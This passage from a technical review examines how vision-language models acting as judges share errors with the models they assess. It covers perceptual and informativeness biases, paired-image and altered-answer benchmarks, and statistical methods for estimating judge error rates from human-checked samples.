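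For each of five models, the researchers then drew 200 items at random from those it had diagnosed correctly and 200 from those it had misdiagnosed. The model answered the original question for each item, with these accuracies:

| Model | Error diagnosed correctly | Error misdiagnosed | Difference in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 87.0% | 71.5% | 15.5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-pro | 85.0% | 72.0% | 13.0 |
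| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 85.5% | 74.5% | 11.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 80.5% | 71.0% | 9.5 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 75.0% | 72.5% | 2.5 |

For the first four models, the difference is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of this size. LLaMA-4-Maverick's 2.5-point difference could easily be noise.

Predicting verdicts from answers requires knowing how often the judge misdiagnoses errors on questions it answered wrong and on questions it answered right. GPT-5.2 diagnosed 64.3% of all the errors correctly. Weighting its two samples to match that rate gives a misdiagnosis rate of about 55% for errors on questions it answered wrong and about 31% for those on questions it answered right. Its own answers therefore help predict its diagnoses, but not reliably in any particular case.

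A model can also notice that something is wrong but name the wrong type of error, so a wrong diagnosis does not mean that it accepted the chain. When a separate test added a "no error" option, LLaMA-4-Maverick's score fell from 39.5% to 18.1%, which suggests that it accepted many faulty chains, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 64.3% to 58.5%. Like FOCUS and other benchmarks built from inserted errors, this one does not show how judges treat the mistakes a student makes on its own. It also contains no correct chains, so it cannot measure false rejections.

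Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, examined the link between a judge's own answers and its assessments item by item, in language models without images. Eleven judges answered questions themselves and then assessed other models' answers to the same questions. On MMLU Pro, a benchmark of knowledge questions, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89 as a judge on the questions it answered correctly and 33 on the rest. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts. This gap overstates the link, because the questions Llama could answer were also easier for the other models, so more of the answers it assessed there were right. Judges tend to say "correct", which raises their scores when most answers are correct.

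Lin and colleagues removed this effect with a partial correlation. Let G be 1 when the judge's own answer is right, J be 1 when its verdict is right, and A be 1 when the answer under assessment is right. Then

$$r_{GJ\mid A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{JA}^2)}}$$

where each r on the right is an ordinary correlation. If a judge followed the matching rule on yes/no questions, its verdict would be right exactly when its own answer was right, and the partial correlation would be 1. Across eleven judges and three benchmarks, the value was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never above 0.5. Part of the shortfall is harmless, since on questions with more options a judge with a different wrong answer can still correctly reject the student's. But some of the strongest judges scored only around 60% on wrong answers to MMLU Pro questions that they had answered correctly themselves.

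The judge's own mistakes may predict false rejections better than false acceptances. In a study of text-only models, *Variation in Verification* (2025) traces 39.1% of false rejections on hard problems to mistakes the judge made when solving the problem itself. Harder problems made judges reject more right answers, but had no consistent effect on how well they spotted wrong ones. A judge's general ability is also an unreliable guide to which errors it will accept. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found that better problem solvers gave more accurate verdicts overall, but accepted more wrong answers from themselves and related models.

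### Perceptual judgment bias

Park and colleagues use the term "perceptual judgment bias" for a judge's failure to mark down an answer that contradicts the image. They count an error whenever the judge scores a visually false answer at least as high as the correct one. If the judge had perceived the image correctly when asked directly, they call the error "response anchoring", because the judge followed the answer's text instead of the image.

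To separate response anchoring from misperception, the researchers took correct answers and altered visual details such as colors, counts or positions, leaving the rest of the reasoning intact. The judge compared each original with its altered version. It also answered a direct question about the image, and the researchers used this answer as evidence of what it had perceived. The results, as shares of all comparisons, were:

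| Judge | Wrong verdicts | Direct answer also wrong | Direct answer right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 23.5% | 9.4% | 14.1% |

Flex-Judge had answered the direct question correctly in 60% of the cases where its verdict was wrong, so comparing answers alone would have missed those errors. The split may somewhat overstate response anchoring, because a judge can guess the direct question correctly without having seen the relevant detail. The figures also do not give the acceptance rate a_right from the formula above, which would require dividing by the number of direct questions the judge answered correctly.

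Judges were more than 80% accurate when the altered answer also contained bad reasoning, but their accuracy fell by more than ten points when only the visual details were false. They were evidently using flaws in the text to find the bad answer. A student's hallucination may have no such flaw, since a fluent paragraph can describe an object that isn't there.

The reasoning shown with an answer also affects text-only judges. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that visible reasoning misled judges in similar ways whether they were assessing their own answers or another model's. But faulty reasoning does not necessarily stop a model from answering correctly. When Shi and colleagues added the faulty chains to the prompt and asked five multimodal models the original questions, accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points. This result is consistent with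 the idea that a wrong answer can distort a judge's verdict even when the judge still has the knowledge needed to reject it, although these models were different from Park and colleagues' judges and most of the errors were not visual.

### Informativeness bias

Judges can also favor an answer because it offers more detail, which *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) calls informativeness bias. In one of the paper's examples, the question asks for the name of a park, which the image does not show. One answer states this, while the other gives an invented name and describes it as inscribed on a bench. When asked the question directly, the judge correctly answers that the image does not reveal the name, but when comparing the two answers, it prefers the one with the invented name.

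To measure the bias, the researchers used pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. GPT-4o decided which answer in each pair was more informative, without seeing the image. In samples from two benchmarks, its choices matched those of human annotators 91% and 94% of the time. The researchers then compared each judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer with its accuracy on pairs where people preferred the less informative one.

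On the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of the pairs in which the fuller answer was better and only 26.3% of the pairs in which it was worse. The gap was 59.0 points, compared with 40.6 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 29.5 for Phi-4-multimodal. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was still 66.5% because the fuller answer was better in about two-thirds of the pairs. With equal numbers of both kinds, it would have been about 56%.

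The image made little difference to these verdicts, since GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only one point without it. Answer length explains part of the preference for detail, but GPT-4o's gap was still 44.6 points after the researchers lengthened the shorter answers without adding information.

This bias toward fuller answers is systematic and could teach a student to add unsupported detail. The judge and the student don't have to misperceive the same images for this to happen, so a judge with independent answer errors could still accept many of the student's hallucinations. However, Zou and colleagues give only examples, not a count, of judges preferring wrong answers whose errors they can recognize. Their experiment shows a large preference for fuller answers, but it doesn't measure how often a judge with that preference also knew the right answer. Human preferences also reflect more than accuracy,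 so some of the less detailed answers may have won for other reasons.

### Giving the judge its own answer

If judges often fail to use what they know, one remedy is to have them answer first and then compare the student's answer with their own. This would also make answer errors a better predictor of verdict errors. When Lin and colleagues gave text-only judges their own answers as references, the partial correlation rose by about 0.35 on average and exceeded 0.5 in 22 of 33 cases. But the verdicts improved only when the references were good enough. On MMLU Pro, the method beat ordinary judging once the judge's own accuracy exceeded about 50%.

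The benefit is less certain for images. In Zou and colleagues' experiment, the reference raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26.3% to 31.8% on pairs where the fuller answer was worse, but lowered it from 85.3% to 80.7% on the other pairs. Overall accuracy fell slightly because the judge began to penalize true details its own answer had left out. They got better results when the judge corrected both candidate answers against the image, merged them into one reference, and then chose between the candidates. This raised GPT-4o's overall accuracy to 75.8%, though it was still right on only 45.3% of the pairs where the fuller answer was worse. Any mistake the judge misses while correcting the candidates can end up in the reference.

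A reference cannot help much when the judge makes the same mistake as the student. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied six models that assessed their own answers to questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. The models also answered the questions again without seeing their first answers. When the first answer was wrong, the second repeated the error or was compatible with it 79.0% of the time. Each model was both judge and student, so the overlap is probably higher than it would be for two different models.

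Jin and colleagues had more success with a narrower question. When a model accepted an answer but gave a different one on the second attempt, they had it identify the smallest visual detail that would distinguish the two. The model then examined that detail in a fresh session without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule turned the observation into a verdict. This revoked 23.9% of the false acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones. The check only runs when the two answers differ, so it can't catch an error that the model repeats exactly.

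### Choosing what to measure

A judge's own answers help narrow down a long list of candidate judges, especially on short questions with an answer key. They show which judges make the same mistakes as the student, and a developer can reuse them as the student changes. They also give a reasonable approximation of which errors a judge will accept during training, provided that a sample of its verdicts confirms that it compares each student answer with its own.

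Before training, the developer needs the judge's verdicts on the student's actual answers, in the format that training will use. This matters most for long descriptions and preference pairs, where fluency and detail can influence the judge. The developer can calculate the error-conditional agreement and the false rejection rate only from verdicts. A judge that shares few answer errors with the student may still do badly on both measures.

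Recording both the judge's own answer and its verdict on each item helps explain why it accepts errors. The judge should answer in a separate session, before it sees the student's text, and the question should concern the exact detail in dispute. Repeating the question several times helps distinguish a stable answer from a lucky guess. If the judge consistently gives the student's wrong answer and accepts it, the two models probably share a failure of perception or knowledge, and a judge with a different encoder or different training may help. If the judge consistently answers correctly but still accepts the error, the problem is in how it reaches its verdict.

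Better prompts or training may fix the second problem without replacing the judge. Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge on about 3,000 examples to rank correct answers first, visually false answers second, and answers that were both visually false and badly reasoned last. After training, the judge answered the question correctly itself but gave the wrong verdict in 7.6% of comparisons, down from 14.1%. It got both the answer and the verdict wrong in 6.7%, down from 9.4%.

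The split also limits how much each remedy can achieve. In the example above, judge B had answered the question correctly for 24 of the 120 errors it accepted. If a new prompt made it use those correct answers to reject all 24 errors and changed nothing else, error-conditional agreement would fall from 60% to 48%. To reduce agreement further, the judge would have to stop accepting errors on questions that it also gets wrong.

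## How do paired images and altered answers expose shared failures?

When a judge accepts a wrong answer about an image, it may have misperceived the image, guessed from habit or followed the wording of the answer. Changing one thing at a time helps separate these causes. Paired images change the picture but keep the question, while altered answers change the text but keep the picture.

### One question, two pictures

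Suppose two similar photographs show a dog, facing left in the first and right in the second. The question for both is "Is the dog facing left?", so the correct answers are yes and no. A model that answers yes regardless of the image will get the second one wrong.

Pair scoring gives credit only when the model answers correctly for both images. A model that always says yes gets 50% of the answers right but 0% of the pairs. A model that guesses at random also gets 50% of the answers right, but it gets 25% of the pairs.

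The two scores together show how a model fails. Let a be the share of answers that are right and b the share of pairs on which both are right. On a question with two options, a model that gets exactly one image right has given the same answer to both, and a model that gets neither right has swapped the answers. Since a equals b plus half the share of pairs with one right answer,

$$\text{same answer to both} = 2(a-b), \qquad \text{answers swapped} = 1 - 2a + b$$

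*NaturalBench* (2024), a benchmark of 7,600 two-option questions in English, reports both scores for many models. The last two columns here follow from the formulas and are rounded:

| Model | Answers right | Pairs right | Same answer to both | Answers swapped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 50% | 25% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 68.9% | 39.6% | 59% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 34% | 1% |
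| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 67.5% | 31% | 1% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 25% | 1% |

In nearly all the failed pairs, the model gave the same answer to both images. It may do this because it has a default answer or because it can't see the difference between the images. To investigate, the researchers moved the probability threshold for choosing between the two options until the model gave different answers to the two images. GPT-4o's share of correct pairs rose from 65.0% to 94.0%, and LLaVA-1.5-13B's from 38.6% to 86.2%. Chance is 50% under this method, so both models usually gave an answer more probability on the image where it was correct, though not always enough to change their response. The adjustment requires knowing which images form a pair, so it is useful only for diagnosis.

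### The joint test

In a test of the judge, the student answers the question for both images of each pair, and the judge then assesses each answer separately. If the student gives the same answer for both images, the judge receives the same question and answer twice, with only the image changed. It should accept the answer once and reject it once. The wording, length and fluency are identical, so they can't explain a difference between the verdicts.

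Suppose a student fails on 200 pairs, each time by repeating its answer, and a judge gives these verdicts:

| Where the answer is right | Where the answer is wrong | Pairs |
|---|---|---:|
| Accepts | Rejects | 66 |
| Accepts | Accepts | 104 |
| Rejects | Rejects | 14 |
| Rejects | Accepts | 16 |

The judge accepted 120 of the 200 wrong answers, so error-conditional agreement on the failed pairs is 60%. In 104 of those 120 cases, it also accepted the answer for the other image, so changing the image did not change its verdict.

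This alone does not show that the judge shares the student's weaknesses, because a judge that accepted everything would have an error-conditional agreement of 100%. In a pair, the right answer for one image is a plausible wrong answer for the other, so one can also give the judge wrong answers on the pairs that the student got right. If it accepts 60% of the wrong answers on the pairs the student failed and 20% on the others, its mistakes are concentrated where the student's are. If it accepts 60% on both, it is too lenient in general. A difference could still arise because some pairs are harder for every model, so the comparison needs the same control for difficulty as error consistency does.

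As in ordinary tests, the judge's own answers help show whether it shares a failure of perception or habit with the model or has a problem with its verdicts. Here, the judge answers for both images.

### How researchers find the pairs

*Eyes Wide Shut?* introduced the Multimodal Visual Patterns benchmark (MMVP), which targets the blind spots of the CLIP encoder. The researchers compared CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. They searched two large image collections for pairs of images whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, so CLIP encoded these images almost identically while DINOv2 separated them. The researchers then wrote questions about the details CLIP had missed, such as which way a dog is facing. The benchmark has 150 pairs and 300 questions,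 and people answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. In late 2023, GPT-4V got 38.7% of the pairs right and LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7%, about the same as random guessing.

Those models are long out of date, but the benchmark is still used. *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) uses MMVP's pair scores to evaluate training meant to reduce hallucination. *ESC* (2026) reports scores by pair and by question, and uses fixed rules to extract the chosen option from each response. Fixed rules are especially useful for testing a judge because a model that graded the answers could share the judge's errors.

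NaturalBench starts from photographs with captions. It pairs two photographs when models of the CLIP type match one of them to the other's caption. If S(i, t) is a model's similarity score for image i and caption t, the images i₀ and i₁ with captions t₀ and t₁ form a mismatch when

$$S(i_0,t_0) < S(i_0,t_1) \quad\text{or}\quad S(i_0,t_0) < S(i_1,t_0)$$

or when the same happens for the second image and its caption. For one of the two photograph collections, both a CLIP model and a related model, BLIP-2, had to mismatch the pair. ChatGPT then used the captions to write two questions with opposite answers for the two images. The researchers kept a question only if two people, looking at the images, agreed on the answer.

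Each NaturalBench group contains two images and two questions, which require four answers. A random guesser would get all four right in 6.25% of groups, while people did so in 92.1%. Among 2025 models, o3 scored 55.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 47.3%.

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) includes many image pairs made by manually flipping pictures, masking parts of them, or changing their text, objects or colors. One edited map swaps Delaware and Arizona, so a model that relies on its knowledge of geography gets the states' positions wrong. The benchmark has 346 images, 181 of them edited, and 1,129 yes/no questions. GPT-4V answered 38.4% of the questions about edited images correctly. It scored 31.4% on a stricter measure that counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the image. Random answers scored 15.6% on this measure, below the 25%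 expected with two versions, because some questions have more than two.

Guan and colleagues also tried to separate habit from misperception. If a model answers correctly for the original image and repeats that answer for the edited one, they attribute the error to language habits. But a model that fails to notice the edit will also repeat its answer. The 178 questions that HallusionBench asks without an image provide better evidence, because a model can only answer them from habit or by guessing.

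Newer models still have trouble with such comparisons, as CounterCount's altered images showed. *PhysCount* (2026), another counting benchmark, reports a group accuracy of 13.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 7.8% for Muse-Glimmer-30B. These figures are not comparable with NaturalBench's, because the models had to give numbers instead of choosing between two options. None of these benchmark scores measures how much a student's and a judge's failures overlap, because that requires both models' results on each pair.

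### Do models inherit CLIP's weaknesses?

*Eyes Wide Shut?* groups the MMVP questions into nine visual patterns, such as direction, counting and viewpoint, and correlates each model's scores on these patterns with CLIP's. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, the two CLIP-based models discussed earlier. It was also high for Google's closed models Bard (0.79) and Gemini (0.72), but only 0.31 for GPT-4. The high values for Bard and Gemini could mean that they had encoders similar to CLIP, or that some visual patterns are hard for models in general.

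Each correlation is based on only nine points, so a value of 0.71 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.1 and 0.9. CLIP's scores are also imprecise. The version of MMVP for encoders has just 15 pairs per pattern, so a single pair changes a score by 6.67 points. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) advises against interpreting individual patterns for this reason. In the results of *Eyes Wide Shut?*, two versions of OpenAI's CLIP that differ mainly in image resolution have a correlation of only about 0.21 across the nine patterns. A model's correlation with either version is therefore hard to treat as a precise measure of inheritance.

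Changing the encoder gives more direct evidence. Gradually replacing the CLIP features in a LLaVA model with DINOv2 features raised the share of pairs the model got right from 5.5% to a peak of 18.7%, at 75% DINOv2, but its instruction-following score fell from 81.8 to 75.8. Doubling the image tokens by raising the resolution had almost no effect. In LLaVA-1.5, interleaving the two kinds of features raised the share of correct pairs from 24.7% to 28.0%, a gain of five pairs.

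These gains probably overstate DINOv2's general advantage, since the researchers had selected pairs that DINOv2 could separate. They repeated the LLaVA-1.5 experiment with MAE, an encoder they hadn't used to select the pairs, and the score still rose by four pairs. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) aligned three CLIP models with DINOv2 and raised their scores on the encoder version of MMVP by 2.2 to 3.0 points, or three to four pairs out of 135. The encoder clearly contributes to the failures, but these small changes don't show that it causes most of them.

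Other evidence supports Veikherman and colleagues' finding that many failures arise after encoding. *Readout Blindness* (2026) reports that vision-language models' scores do not reflect spatial direction, even though their frozen encoders retain it. *The Cost of Language* (Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that reached the same conclusion. A judge and student can therefore fail on the same pair for different reasons. One may lack the visual information, while the other has it but still gives its usual answer.

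### Changing the answer instead of the image

Paired images work best for short questions with clear answers. Student models also write long descriptions, and it is hard to find a second image that reverses exactly one claim in a paragraph. It is much easier to keep the image, change one claim in a correct description, and check whether the judge detects the error.

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) introduces FOCUS, a benchmark of 4,089 altered outputs covering 40 kinds of alteration. There are 1,253 text answers with an inserted error, such as a red car described as blue or a statue added to a park. Another 1,844 are altered images for testing judges of image generation. The remaining 992 are harmless edits to text or images, which should not affect the judge's verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the correct text answers and the altered versions, and people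 checked the alterations.

The researchers tested four judges, giving each the same prompts. With single scores, the judge rated the correct and altered answers separately, and an error counted as missed if the score did not change. In pairwise comparison, the judge saw both answers and missed the error if it failed to choose the correct one alone. The judges compared each pair in both orders. With the simplest prompts, the results for text answers were:

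| Judge | Errors missed, single scores | Errors missed, pairwise | Harmless edits, same score | Harmless edits, judged equal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.3% | 13.1% | 43.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 15.7% | 47.8% | 18.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 22.8% | 43.1% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 40.6% | 14.3% | 50.0% | 14.0% |

Pairwise comparison missed far fewer errors, but it also led judges to prefer one answer when both were equally good. They recognized these ties in fewer than one in five cases. In preference training, such verdicts would create pairs in which the preferred answer is no more accurate than the rejected one.

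GPT-5.4's single scores stayed the same for 44.1% of the answers with errors and 47.8% of those with harmless edits, so a changed score was weak evidence of an error. These percentages don't distinguish increases from decreases, so errors may still have lowered scores more often than harmless edits did.

This problem also affects one of the paper's recommendations. Judges appeared to miss fewer errors when they gave separate scores for qualities such as trustworthiness and visual grounding. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share of errors missed fell from 41.6% to 24.6%. But the share of harmless edits that left its scores unchanged fell almost as much, from 43.1% to 26.3%. An error counted as missed only if none of the relevant scores changed, so using more scores gave the judge more chances to appear to detect it.

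The kind of error mattered too. Khan and colleagues sorted the errors in text answers into four categories:

- Visual grounding covers wrong objects, colors and positions, invented details, and omissions.
- Semantic interpretation covers mistakes about context or culture, such as calling a kimono a sari.
- Visual reasoning covers wrong numbers, causes and sequences of events.
- Long-form generation covers passages that conflict with the image or drift away from its subject.

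When giving single scores, judges most often missed errors in visual grounding and semantic interpretation. Pairwise comparison substantially reduced misses in both categories. Visual grounding is the closest category to hallucination, but it also includes vague descriptions, such as calling a Tesla a "vehicle". A hallucination study using FOCUS should exclude these descriptions because they can still be true.

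More reasoning reduced missed errors in text answers when judges gave single scores, but generally increased them in pairwise comparison. Judges also sometimes mentioned an error in their explanation without lowering the score.

### Inserted errors are not the student's own

FOCUS measures whether a judge can find errors that another model was instructed to insert. It doesn't measure whether the judge shares the student's own errors, which come from the student's perception or learned tendencies. The judge may easily reject an inserted blue car that the student would never have reported, yet accept a familiar object that both models tend to hallucinate.

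Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers in FOCUS and was also one of the four judges, so it may have preferred the correct answers partly because they were its own unaltered text. It had the lowest miss rate in pairwise comparison, but the experiment can't show how much of this advantage came from better vision.

To adapt the method, one can start with a mistake the student made and have a person correct it with the smallest possible change. If the student wrote "a red train with six cars" and the train has four, the corrected version differs by one word. The judge then compares the two versions in both orders, or assesses each separately. This tests the judge on a real hallucination while keeping the rest of the answer constant.

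To check whether the judge has particular trouble with this student's mistakes, one can also insert an unrelated model's errors of the same kind into answers about the same images. Suppose the judge rejects 85% of the unrelated model's miscounts but only 45% of the student's. If the two sets are similarly plausible and difficult, the gap suggests that the judge and student share a weakness. If the judge instead rejects 45% of both, it is probably just bad at counting.

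### Removing or redrawing the image

A simple control is to ask the same questions without the image. On several older benchmarks, a version of GPT-3.5 trained only on questions and answers sometimes matched LLaVA-1.5, which had access to the images. On NaturalBench, whose balanced pairs are designed to prevent this, it stayed at chance. Paruchuri and colleagues also cite models that achieved top scores on questions about chest X-rays without access to any X-rays.

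In the joint test, both the student and the judge should repeat their tasks without the image. If the student gives the same wrong answer and the judge still accepts it, they probably share a language habit. If they both err only when they see the image, a shared misperception is more likely. But a missing image is unusual input, and a model may refuse to answer. Guan and colleagues therefore count an uncertain answer as acceptable when there is no image. Using the other image from the pair instead avoids this problem, because the model still receives a normal photograph.

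Paruchuri and colleagues removed visual detail inside the model by replacing each vector that represents part of an image with the nearest of 256 typical vectors. Across seven models and six visual tasks, accuracy fell by an average of 6.5 points. Doing the same to the text after the image lowered accuracy by 25.9 points. That text included the question and the answer options, so the difference does not prove that models ignore images and rely on learned patterns. The small visual effect suggests that many correct answers did not depend on fine visual detail at that stage of processing, which makes correct answers weak evidence that a model used the image closely.

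Another control changes an image's appearance but keeps its content. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, drew the same data as a chart in eight styles, varying features such as the plotting software, colors and fonts. The right answer stayed the same, and a program could calculate it exactly. The three models tested gave at least one inconsistent answer on 59% to 73% of the questions. Changing the plotting software caused more than twice as much disagreement as changing any other feature.

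When the student and judge are tested together, redrawing a chart in eight styles helps separate accidental errors from systematic ones. If the student misreads the chart in only one style, the mistake may depend on a minor visual feature. If the student gives the same wrong answer in all eight and the judge accepts it each time, the shared error does not depend on the style. A reliable judge should keep its verdict when only the style changes, and revise it when new data makes the answer false.

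Consistency is still not evidence that an answer is right. Khanbayov and Kurban derive a condition under which it would be. Let P be the probability of the right answer across styles and β the probability of the most common wrong answer. They call the errors diffuse at level L if

$$\beta \le \frac{1-P}{L}$$

If the most common answer overall is wrong, its share is β, which cannot exceed 1/L, so an answer that appears in more than 1/L of the styles must be right. When all the errors are the same wrong answer, L is 1 and no level of agreement guarantees that the answer is right. On the questions where the models' most common answer was wrong, the median estimate of L was between 1.33 and 1.50, which gives a threshold between 67% and 75%. Since these are medians, about half of those questions had more concentrated errors and would need a higher threshold. In the same study, a model trained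 on its own most common answers lost accuracy in all five runs.

This control is cleaner with charts than with photographs. Cropping a photograph may remove the object in question, and flipping it reverses left and right, so someone has to check that each change preserves the right answer. The charts were synthetic and the models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates of inconsistency may not apply to real photographs or current models.

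### Pairs selected for one model's failures

Difficult pairs reveal more errors for the same number of questions, but they can misrepresent how often a judge will share the student's errors in training. *un²CLIP* (2025) notes that the MMVP pairs were adversarial to the original CLIP model. A student and judge built on CLIP will therefore fail together more often on these pairs than on ordinary ones.

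Suppose a CLIP-based student fails on 80% of the pairs in CLIP's blind spot and on 10% of other pairs. A judge built on CLIP accepts the wrong answer at the same rates, and within each group the two fail independently. The measured overlap then depends on how many blind-spot pairs the test contains:

| Share of blind-spot pairs | Student's failure rate | Error-conditional agreement | Phi |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
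| 10% | 17% | 43% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 45% | 72% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 0 |

If 10% of ordinary pairs fall in the blind spot, error-conditional agreement in normal use would be 43%. A test with 50% blind-spot pairs raises both this agreement, to 72%, and phi. When every pair is in the blind spot, agreement reaches 80%, but phi falls to zero because the remaining failures are independent. A real benchmark usually contains a mixture, since not every pair that CLIP encodes alike causes an error. Selecting blind-spot pairs is therefore likely to raise the correlation, but it can hide it if all the pairs are equally hard.

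Selecting blind-spot pairs also distorts comparisons between judges. A judge that fails on 10% of all pairs, independently of the student, would have an error-conditional agreement of 10% on any of these tests. Its advantage over the CLIP-based judge would grow from 33 points on ordinary pairs to 70 on the blind-spot pairs. A judge built on DINOv2 would benefit even more from MMVP, because the benchmark excludes pairs that DINOv2 encodes alike, so the judge's own blind spots would hardly appear.

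The most direct correction is to include ordinary images from the collection that the developer will use for training. They need not come in pairs, as long as someone has checked the answers. One can then measure the overlap separately for ordinary images and for images in the blind spot, and weight the results by how common each group is:

$$\text{error-conditional agreement} = \frac{\sum_h W_h\, e_h\, a_h}{\sum_h W_h\, e_h}$$

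Here W_h is the share of training images in group h, e_h is the student's error rate in that group, and a_h is the share of those errors that the judge accepts. In the example, the formula gives (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1)/(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1), or 43%, regardless of how many difficult pairs the test contained. MMVP alone can't provide this estimate because it contains no ordinary images.

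Another correction is to select difficult pairs with a third model that neither the student nor the judge is built on. If the student uses CLIP and the judge uses a different encoder, one could look for images that DINOv2 encodes alike but people can easily tell apart. People would replace MMVP's second encoder, so the search would not favor another model's strengths. If the student and judge still fail together on these pairs, their overlap is not just a result of testing them on CLIP's known weaknesses.

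The third model must be different from the other two, which is hard to ensure. NaturalBench still relies on CLIP and related models to select its pairs, even though it does not target any particular question-answering model. Different versions of CLIP also fail on many of the same pairs. On the encoder version of MMVP, OpenAI's CLIP scored about 19%, and the best alternative, trained on different data, scored only 39%. Selecting several sets of pairs, each with a different kind of encoder, would show how much the result depends on the choice of encoder.

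Sample size limits all these comparisons, because only the student's failures count toward error-conditional agreement. A student that fails on 30% of MMVP's 150 pairs leaves 45 for the joint test. If the judge accepts the wrong answer on 60% of those, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points. NaturalBench has 3,800 pairs of answers to the same question, so even o3's failure rate of 27% would leave about 1,000 failed pairs. The margin would be about three points, or somewhat more because the two questions in each group share the same images.

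## How can a human-verified subset give a trustworthy estimate?

The tables for judges A and B required knowing which of the student's answers were wrong. A developer usually starts with only a large pool of answers and the judge's verdict on each. People can check only some of the answers against their images, and these form the human-verified subset.

### What the verdicts alone leave open

Judge B accepts 890 of the student's 1,000 answers (120 of them wrong) and rejects 110 (80 of them wrong). It therefore accepts 120 of the 200 wrong answers, an error-conditional agreement of 60%. The verdicts could have been the same with 10 wrong answers among those accepted and 100 among those rejected, which would lower the agreement to 9%. When a yes/no verdict follows from the judge's own answer, each rejection means exactly one of the two models is wrong. An acceptance means both are right or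 both are wrong, and agreement alone can't show which.

If a stronger model labels the answers instead of a human, any errors it shares with the judge make the judge look better than it is. Suppose judge B accepts 120 of 200 errors, or 60%. If the stronger model recognizes all 80 of the errors that B rejects but only 30 of the 120 that B accepts, the estimated acceptance rate is 30/110, or 27%.

Greater accuracy does not remove this risk. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even after controlling for developer and architecture. Using one model's answers as the answer key inflated the scores of models less accurate than it, especially those from the same developer. The same inflation could occur in a training study whose referee is related to the judge.

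Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli's nine text-only judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right. With nine independent judges of similar accuracy, about 99.99% of the unanimous verdicts would have been right.

### Sampling accepted and rejected answers separately

People can check a random sample from each of the judge's two groups and then scale the results up. Suppose they check a fifth of the answers that judge B accepted and half of those it rejected, and the samples happen to match the true proportions:

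| Judge B's verdict | Answers | Checked | Found wrong | Answers each check represents | Estimated wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accepts | 890 | 178 | 24 | 5 | 120 |
| Rejects | 110 | 55 | 40 | 2 | 80 |

The estimate is 120/200, or 60%. Without the weights it would be 24/64, or 37.5%, because the sample overrepresents rejected answers. The same labels give the false rejection rate. People found 154 right answers among the accepted ones and 15 among the rejected ones. After weighting, these represent 770 and 30 answers, so the rate is 30/800, or 3.75%.

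In general, let A be the share of answers that the judge accepts, u the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and v the share of rejected answers that are wrong. Error-conditional agreement is then

$$e = \frac{A\,u}{A\,u + (1-A)\,v}$$

The developer knows A from the verdicts, so people only have to estimate u and v.

Every answer needs a known, nonzero chance of being selected for human checking. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, used Gemma 3 27B to select answers for people to annotate, so that rare kinds of hallucination would appear more often. They note that this selection depends on the model's accuracy. If people checked only the answers that a model flagged, they would never see the errors that this model also makes.

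### How many answers people must check

Suppose the proportions in judge B's table hold in a much larger pool, and the developer wants a 95% margin of error of 5 percentage points. With simple random sampling, only the wrong answers in the sample count toward error-conditional agreement. The number of wrong answers needed is

$$\frac{1.96^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.05^2} \approx 369$$

At an error rate of 20%, people must check about 1,845 answers to find them.

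The weighted estimate is more precise because it also uses the right answers, which help to establish u and v. Its variance is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat e) \approx e^2(1-e)^2\left[\frac{1-u}{u\,n_{\text{acc}}} + \frac{1-v}{v\,n_{\text{rej}}}\right]$$

where n_acc and n_rej are the numbers of accepted and rejected answers that people check. If the developer draws a simple random sample and afterwards weights the two groups by their known sizes, about 940 checks give the same 5-point margin. Choosing the best split in advance, about 705 accepted and 171 rejected answers, lowers the total to about 876. Most of the saving therefore comes from the weights, which can also improve an estimate from a random sample that people have already labeled.

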